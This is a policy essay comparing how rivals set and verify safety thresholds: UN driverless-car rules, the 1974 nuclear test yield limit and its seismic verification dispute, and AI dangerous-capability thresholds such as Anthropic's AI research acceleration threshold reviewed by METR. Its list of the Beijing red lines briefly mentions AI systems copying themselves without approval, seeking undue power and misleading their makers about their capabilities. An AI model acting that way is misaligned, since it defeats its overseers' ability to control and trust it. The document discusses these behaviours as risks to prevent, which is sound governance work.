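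The forum also adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which sets the same technical requirements for members of the 1958 Agreement. It is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, though any member may still decline to apply it.

In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the secretary of the UN working party says the global regulation will "legally enable fully autonomous vehicles." It can do so only once governments put it into their own law, and a member that finds it cannot do this is expected to explain why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

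The United States and China have since taken different approaches. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China has drafted a mandatory national standard, which adds standardized test scenarios to the global rules and was awaiting approval by June, according to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Cars in China could therefore face a fixed set of tests that the global rules do not prescribe.

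### Why pass marks were not enough

Japan's delegate presented the drafts in March 2026 and said they relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*).

The problem is partly that some automated vehicles meet a wider range of dangers than others. A lane-keeping system on a motorway meets a limited range, and Regulation 157's models cover three of them: a car cutting in, a car ahead moving aside to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking. A robotaxi in a city also meets children, roadworks and police officers directing traffic. If regulators published a list of scenarios, manufacturers could tune their software to it, as carmakers tuned their engines to the exhaust test. Fixed tests might also suit one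 company's technology better than another's. The carmakers' and suppliers' federations praised the new approach for leaving room for innovation.

Regulators could instead limit fatal crashes per kilometer, but it would take too long to show that a new car meets the limit. Suppose the limit is one fatal crash per 200 million kilometers, an invented but plausible figure. A car exactly at the limit has a probability of e^(−d/200) of driving d million kilometers without a fatal crash. That probability falls to 5 percent at about 600 million kilometers, so a company would have to drive that far without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its car is below the limit.

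The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles (about 91 million kilometers) without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo reported 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. That distance is long enough to measure injury rates but too short to measure death rates. Regulators would also have to decide whether distance driven before a major software update still counted as evidence of safety.

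### Safety cases and the evidence behind them

The new rules combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. Officials or other assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which includes how the company handles risks and trains staff. The company tests the car in simulations, on tracks and on real roads. It must also monitor its cars after sale and report on their safety.

Manufacturers combine this evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Suppose a company claims that its car is as safe as a careful driver around pedestrians at night. It might split this into two smaller claims, that the car detects people in dark clothing early enough and that it then brakes in time. Thousands of simulated crossings could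 support the claim about detection, and track tests with dummies could support the claim about braking. But the simulations prove little unless the simulator resembles a real street, so the company must also show that it does. A late amendment to the global text requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation tool.

This works better than a pass mark when the evidence has a gap. An assessor who notices that all the simulated pedestrians are adults can ask about children, but a laboratory applying a fixed test would have no reason to.

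Monitoring can correct a safety case that turns out to be wrong, but if regulators wait for crashes, people may be hurt before the error is found. Regulators therefore also want warning signs such as near misses. The European Commission tested some of these signs on 1,402 recorded crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead was one of the better ones. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would pick out the crash about 88 percent of the time. This is useful for spotting problems in a large fleet, but too unreliable to judge a single car.

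The text still includes some numerical requirements. For example, the car must record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. But the text sets no numerical threshold for whether the car as a whole is safe enough.

A safety case is harder to use between governments that distrust each other because it leaves assessors the discretion that, in Theodore Porter's account, strict calculation takes away. Honest assessors can reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and a dishonest one can approve a weak case without getting any calculation wrong. The manufacturer also writes the case and knows far more about the software than the assessor does.

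The text doesn't always specify what assessors should check. In September 2026 British officials pointed out that some requirements had no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. Japan has raised the harder problem that newer systems use a single AI model for everything from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Investigators may be unable to explain or reproduce such a system's mistakes. It is also harder to build an argument from separate claims about detection and braking when the system doesn't separate them.

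### What each state still decides

The new rules keep the term "competent and careful driver" but no longer tie it to one model. Proposed guidance from July 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls it a "general concept." Manufacturers should explain how they apply it and allow for national differences, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company might compare its car with a model driver, and another with a list of good driving behaviors. The manufacturer and whoever reviews its safety case now make the choice that was set in an annex to Regulation 157.

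An international text can still influence a national choice about risk, as it did in Britain. The country's law commissions had considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Opinion was divided, and some respondents to a 2025 government inquiry thought the careful driver too low a standard for a machine. In June 2026 the government proposed the careful-driver standard anyway, partly because a stricter one would require more of companies than the UN rules did and could delay the cars. The government was thus using a phrase that experts in Geneva had kept vague enough for everyone to accept as an argument against requiring more safety at home. Britain does plan to keep its own authorization step, in addition to approval of the vehicle's design.

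Even the definitions involve choices about whose interests count. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" to whom the car must respond. Some experts asked whether this would include insects, and the participants put off the question. The draft already listed animal behaviors that the car must handle, but requiring the car to handle a deer as a hazard is different from requiring it to protect the deer.

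States also keep their own traffic laws and liability rules. In Britain, a 2024 law protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself. Shenzhen's 2022 rules hold the driver responsible if there is one. If there isn't, responsibility falls first on the car's owner or manager. The same crash could therefore have different legal consequences in the two places, even if both used the same safety case.

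The question of approval was easier to leave open under the 1998 Agreement. In the global text, the drafters replaced a reference to an "approval authority" with the word "assessment," which also suits American self-certification. Members of the 1958 Agreement have a harder task, because a country that applies Regulation 185 must accept another country's judgment of a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the text's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those receiving an approval. Britain replied that they would apply only to those granting one.

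Governments are already seeking more say over foreign approvals. A July 2026 proposal on the older lane-keeping rule, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require the approving authority to consult authorities in the receiving countries at least 30 days before granting approval, and provide a way to settle disputes. A UN working party approved an amended version. The carmakers' and suppliers' federations had opposed mandatory advance notice when a similar procedure came up in April.

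### American and Chinese restrictions

The votes in Geneva did not lift the restrictions that the United States and China place on each other's vehicles and data. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling connected cars with Chinese or Russian automated driving software, starting with model year 2027. The department feared that a foreign government could use such cars to collect data or could interfere with them on the road. A Chinese company could therefore meet every requirement of the global regulation and still be unable to sell its software in the United States.

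China's restrictions concern data more than sales. Since October 2021, companies have had to store important car data in China, including footage of a car's surroundings that shows faces or license plates, and pass a security review before sending it abroad. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla take its training video out of the country and that the United States would not let the company train its system in China.

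Limits on moving data abroad matter more for a safety case than for a crash test. A foreign regulator can buy a car and crash it, but may be unable to check a claim about driving in Shanghai if the recordings cannot leave China. The new regulation avoids this problem because it does not require countries to accept each other's assessments. Governments that wanted to rely on each other's pre-release tests of AI models would also have to agree on who may see the evidence.

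Drafting has continued despite the restrictions. The group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to propose changes, including any for cars driven by a single AI model.

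## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Unlike an unsafe robotaxi, a nuclear warhead mainly endangers other countries. Even so, in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the yield of their underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and one kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

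The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a close precedent for military rivals who want to set a numerical limit on a dangerous capability. The two sides faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain by secretly exceeding the limit. Each also had to estimate the size of explosions on territory it could not enter. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but they took until 1990 to agree on how to verify compliance and bring the treaty into force.

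### A blank space for the number

The delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and had it printed on special treaty paper with the limit left blank. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that his country's weapons and defense ministries had wanted a quota, with one or two tests above 1,000 kilotons, three or four at 500, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss figures, and the Soviet delegation realized that a quota would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The need for monitoring therefore helped produce a single limit but did not determine how high it would be.

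Two accounts of how the leaders chose the limit differ, but neither mentions a seismologist. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Kissinger's former deputy gave Timerbaev a different version ten years later. In that version, the American military wanted 600, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then held out for 150. When the foreign minister objected, the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen.

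Van der Vink and Paine point out that stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons just as readily. They think the two countries chose 150 mainly because it did little to hinder the American weapons program. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site. By then both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. The limit did not apply until 1976, and before then the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield.

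After that, the two countries conducted roughly 500 more tests before the treaty came into force. They kept developing new warheads, helped by better methods of predicting a large explosion from a smaller one. Yield was a convenient quantity to measure, but many supporters of test limits cared more about stopping new weapons, which the treaty did not do.

The negotiators also had to deal with explosions used to dig canals or create space for storing gas, which nobody can reliably tell apart from weapon tests. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to each of these explosions. The two sides classified explosions by location, so any explosion at a test site counted as a weapon test and peaceful ones had to take place elsewhere. This rule was easy to apply, but a government could still disguise a weapon test as construction work.

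### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion shakes the surrounding rock, and seismic stations thousands of kilometers away record the waves. The first to arrive are usually P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as sound does air. Seismologists calculate the magnitude as

m = log₁₀(A / T) + B,

where A is the size of the wave, T is the duration of one cycle, and B corrects for distance. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they know. For the Americans these were mainly tests in Nevada, along with some French tests in the Sahara.

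The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude there. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a relation for each site, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

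Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Suppose a Soviet explosion has a magnitude of 6.1. Under the Nevada relation, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, which gives a yield of about 490 kilotons. Under the Semipalatinsk relation, it is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.2, which gives about 160 kilotons. The first estimate looks like a flagrant violation of the 150-kiloton limit, while the second is within the ordinary error of a legal test.

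American analysts did not have a separate Soviet formula in the 1970s. They used their own and subtracted a "bias correction" from the magnitude to allow for the geology. The official figures were secret, but the two relations above show how much the correction mattered:

| Subtracted from a magnitude of 6.1 | Yield under the Nevada relation |
|---|---|
| nothing | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
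| 0.4 | 160 kilotons |

The Americans had evidence from their own tests that the Nevada formula needed a correction. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Even with the right correction, yield estimates vary. Officials usually described the uncertainty as a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of estimates for a true 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half should fall between about 118 and 190. A country that tests exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it about half the time.

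The treaty included a way to improve the correction. Each side was to describe the geology of its test areas and disclose the yields of two explosions in each, so that the other could adjust its formula. But they had to exchange this information only once the treaty was ratified, and American senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted the estimates. The two sides did not exchange the information until June 1988. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, notes that neither side could independently check the yields the other disclosed.

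### The "likely violation" dispute

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring center began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate a Soviet test.

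That caution might have been reasonable as a decision rule, but the panel built it into a number meant to describe a property of the rock. Anyone who saw the resulting yields could mistake them for best estimates. The treaty set a limit but gave no rule for judging uncertain estimates. A side agreement excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly.

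By 1985 the United States had sent Moscow 13 inquiries about suspected breaches, and Moscow had sent eight to the United States. Timerbaev says both sides made these inquiries quietly. President Reagan's administration made the dispute public, repeatedly telling Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty.

Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in talks on testing, told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. He thought this mattered because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. William Burns, who directed the arms control agency, testified the next year that the government could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he said. This was a mistake in logic, because being unable to measure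 a test accurately is not evidence that it broke the limit.

Many seismologists thought the rock at the test sites was the explanation. In *Physics Today*, Evernden and Marsh (1987), a government geophysicist and a defense analyst, set out the case for a bias between the sites. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University recalculated the yields of Soviet tests and concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that others had generally overestimated them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American warheads, also found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

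The congressional study answered Barker by calculating that, if the uncertainty is a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance that three such tests in a row would all be measured that low is about one in 64,000, but only if the errors are independent. If the bias correction were too large, every Soviet test would be underestimated, and a government that knew this could exploit it. The study acknowledged this problem. Officials therefore had a sound argument for calibrating the Soviet site, but that argument did not support their accusation.

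The government also changed its mind about how accurate a measurement had to be. In 1974 it had accepted a factor of two at 90 percent confidence, equal to a factor of about 2.5 at the 95 percent level used later. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it attributed to CORRTEX, a new American method. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought the government had set the requirement to match CORRTEX.

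To use CORRTEX, a team drills a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. Like seismic methods, CORRTEX infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. For a test near the limit, a one-meter error in the distance to the bomb can shift the result by about 50 kilotons. The congressional study concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. When administration witnesses called the study flawed, a House committee asked for their technical evidence and received none.

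CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it could not help to enforce a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine believe that opponents of such a ban favored CORRTEX for this reason. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had its own seismic project in the Soviet Union. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, gave much the same account in 1988, writing that officials who hoped to hold off further limits regarded the method's shortcomings "as virtues."

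### Two explosions in 1988

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that scientists from each country measure a test at the other's site, using both CORRTEX and seismic methods. At a summit in Washington that December, the two governments agreed to design the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and one near Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both teams brought their own equipment to each site.

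The preparations alone gave the Americans information they had wanted for years. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* quotes one participant as saying that Americans had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data. The Nevada test cost $25 million, which was not unusual for a nuclear test.

The result of the Nevada test embarrassed the United States. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS gave a seismic estimate of 140. The State Department said the test conformed to the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said its yield was clearly below the limit. They may well have been right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 160 kilotons is compatible with any yield from about 123 to 208. But the United States had refused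 to give the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet work on the experiment, said in 2005 that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons. Timerbaev repeats the claim and adds that the Americans asked their guests not to discuss it in public. The claim conflicts with the figure TASS published at the time, and neither man gives a measurement to support it.

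Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*. They combined two kinds of seismic wave and used calibration curves they had before the test. The American government refused to release the official yield, although a Soviet official reportedly said that Moscow had no objection.

Soviet scientists soon published yields for dozens of earlier tests, which let outsiders check the seismic methods. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the larger tests, and van der Vink and Paine report that the yields estimated from its data were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. Ringdal (1989), who analyzed the Norwegian data, also compared two explosions in different parts of the Soviet site. Their worldwide P-wave magnitudes differed by 0.13 more than their yields could explain. Under the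 Semipalatinsk relation, that difference would change an estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5, so even a single test site may need more than one calibration.

### Which came first

The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990. The rules gave inspectors access to test sites and rock samples, and provided for measuring large tests both seismically and on site. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it came into force on December 11.

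*Lab-to-Lab*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, credits the experiment with making this possible. The experiment did let the two sides try out the drilling, the equipment and the presence of foreign scientists before writing rules about them. It also gave skeptical senators firmer evidence than a formula derived in Nevada.

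But much of the political change came earlier. The Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985, and in 1986 it agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council set up seismic stations near its test site. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) describes the experiment as a way to "facilitate an agreement" the leaders were already seeking. The science had changed less. Seismologists had recommended larger bias corrections for a decade, and the US government had raised its own figure several times while continuing to accuse Moscow of violations. The Nevada reading caused no crisis, though a similar reading from a Soviet test a few years earlier would probably have gone into a report on violations. Shared measurement seems to have followed a political decision to settle the dispute, and then helped the two sides carry it out.

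The last Soviet test took place on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so American inspectors never used the new procedures on a Soviet weapon test.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on AI safety. Its most useful lesson for those rivals may be how to calibrate their tests. American and Chinese testers could each run their own tests on the same published model and compare results before either used a score to accuse the other of crossing a capability threshold. Unlike the seismologists, who had the explosion's true yield, the testers would have no correct value to check their results against.

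## Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

Many AI developers have promised to add safeguards or stop work when a model becomes too good at helping with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon. They describe most of these capability thresholds in words such as "significant" and "substantial," which a tester must first turn into a measurement. They have no agreed unit like the kiloton, which American and Soviet officials both accepted even when they argued over how large an explosion had been.

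### The texts now in use

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds. Most of the frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Companies revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, less than three years after the first.

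The European Union's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that companies must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. But companies that sign it set their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and companies must leave a safety margin when they apply them.

Chinese and Western scientists have tried to write common thresholds. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings whose participants include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, produced five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, seek undue power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about whether they could do these things.

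In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework that uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risks. Two months later, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is nonbinding guidance for companies. It covers many risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and grades a system by its purpose, its capability and how widely people use it.

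### The EU's limit on computing power

Only one of these thresholds is a plain number. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and reduce them.

Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. They multiply six by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and by the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

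6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just below the limit. With 120 billion parameters it would be just above.

The count of training operations is far more exact than any measurement of danger, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European limit, yet it competed with the best American models of its day. A model can also do better by working longer on a user's question, which adds nothing to the training count. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same measure but applies from 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European limit.

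The EU allows for the fact that its limit is based on a weak measure of danger. A developer over the limit can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as dangerous. The limit determines who has to answer questions, and officials then judge the answers.

### The same dangers in three wordings

The table paraphrases biological and cyber thresholds from three sources: the "High" level in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the Beijing red lines, and the matching risks in China's Framework 2.0. The thresholds look similar, but differences appear when someone tries to apply them.

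| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Beijing red lines | The system substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | The system carries out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
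| Framework 2.0 | Extremists or terrorists gain the knowledge and ability to design, make and use such weapons | AI makes attacks easier to launch and more efficient |

A model that helped an experienced virologist but not a beginner could cross the Beijing line and stay below OpenAI's "High" level, though OpenAI has a higher level for help to experts. A model that found software flaws for a human hacker could cross OpenAI's cyber threshold but not the Beijing line, because the hacker would carry out the attack. Framework 2.0 identifies more efficient attacks as a risk but sets no threshold for them, even though any competent coding assistant makes some attacks more efficient.

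These differences do not closely follow national borders, since scientists from both sides signed the Beijing text. OpenAI's threshold is narrower partly because a company has to apply it to a product, while the scientists wanted a statement they could all sign. The governments seem to share enough fears to agree on the headings. A joint test would still need to specify the comparison with older tools, the type of user and the amount of help. OpenAI's text specifies only the first two.

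### Substantial help to a novice

If American and Chinese officials agreed that no model may give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, their testers would face the same six decisions as the drafters of the noise rule.

Using the word "novice" already partly determines which harms count, because it focuses attention on lone attackers rather than trained scientists or state programs, which might do more damage. Companies also differ over which harms to include. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, calls it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats.

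Testers could measure exam scores, or they could count how many novices complete a practical task with and without the model. Exam scores are easy to collect, but a person can know the steps of a laboratory procedure and still ruin the sample. The result of the novice test depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so help that has since become common still counts towards the model's measured effect. If testers instead compared each model with its predecessor, five releases that each added 8 percentage points to the success rate would all pass a limit of 10, although together they would add 40.

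Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so testers have to use a harmless stand-in, such as growing a safe virus. They must also decide who counts as a novice, how many weeks participants get, and whether the model's safeguards stay on. Testing history graduates for a weekend may give the opposite result from testing biology graduates for two months, even with the same model.

The right limit depends on how closely the stand-in used in the trial resembles the actual weapon. A limit of 10 percentage points would be unacceptable if it meant ten more successful attacks in every hundred attempts. It makes sense only if the real task is far harder than the trial, and testers have little evidence of how much harder it is. Officials also have to weigh the risk against the model's benefits to medicine, which trials of novices don't measure.

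That leaves the decision rule and the question of who runs the trial.

### A trial with fifty people in each group

Imagine a trial in which 50 novices work without the model and 50 work with it, and the limit is a gain of 10 points. Five people in the first group succeed, or 10 percent, and 13 in the second, or 26 percent. The measured gain is 16 points. Its standard uncertainty is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 50) ≈ 0.075,

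or 7.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true gain probably lies between 1 and 31 points.

| Decision rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails only if the trial proves a gain above 10 | passes | the gain could be as small as 1 |
| The model fails if the measured gain is above 10 | fails | 16 is more than 10 |
| The model passes only if the trial proves a gain below 10 | fails | the gain could be as large as 31 |

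By the formula from the noise example, the true gain has about a 79 percent chance of exceeding the limit. That is good reason to worry, but the data do not determine whether the chance is high enough to justify holding back a useful product. A government will want the last rule if it fears attacks and the first if it fears losing a technological lead.

With groups this small, both strict rules give absurd results. The first would fail a model only if at least 18 of the 50 people using it succeeded, so a model that raised successes from 5 to 17 would pass. The last would fail even a useless model. If five people succeeded in each group, the measured gain would be zero, but the interval would extend to nearly 12 points.

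The rules also give developers different incentives to gather evidence. When only proof of danger counts, a small, careless trial suits the developer because it is unlikely to prove anything. If the success rates stayed at 10 and 26 percent, each group would need about 300 people to bring the bottom of the interval up to 10 points. When the developer must prove safety, it benefits from a larger trial. Two governments could agree on the task, the limit and the statistics and still reach opposite verdicts if they had not settled who bears the burden of proof.

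Real trials have been about this uncertain. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. In a further analysis, the models' plausible effect on a typical task ranged from making success a quarter less likely to making it more than twice as likely. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about models from late 2026.

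Some developers have been cautious when they were unsure whether a model had reached a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its own framework to a range of models that summer, it found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Chinese and American testers thus handled doubt in a similar way without any agreement between their governments. However, they gave up fairly little by being cautious, because the models stayed on the market.

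### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research looks easier to apply because it contains a number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's filings, describes two ways Anthropic can meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to make two years of progress, measured at the baseline pace, in one year. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

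The February 2026 version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it meant doubling progress.

The two readings differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each supplied half of earlier progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times. Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so finding methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as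 much labor. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it met Anthropic's threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." METR (2026), an outside nonprofit evaluator, then reviewed Anthropic's case that the model posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR found the evidence in that case inadequate. It thought a staff survey on the use of the model was too small and too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public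 reports that the model had automated any key field.

The next judgment was much closer. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

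METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The main published measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the acceleration at a factor of about two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much this estimate depends on the method.

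| Estimate of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, to mid-July | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate, to October | about 2 |
| The same, across different ways of analyzing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including other companies' models | 1.4 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3. On either range, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, and the data would support a verdict on either side of the threshold. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to less clearly defined work.

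Cotra, who works for METR but was giving a personal view, had not seen the unredacted report but concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had. In an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company explained that it was judging by its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not by the performance of its current ones. The day before, the company had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document covers a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

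The policy allows this because Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects the doubling. Counting expectations is reasonable because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a rule that required proof would take effect too late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterward. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement. The filing does not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic would not let it publish.

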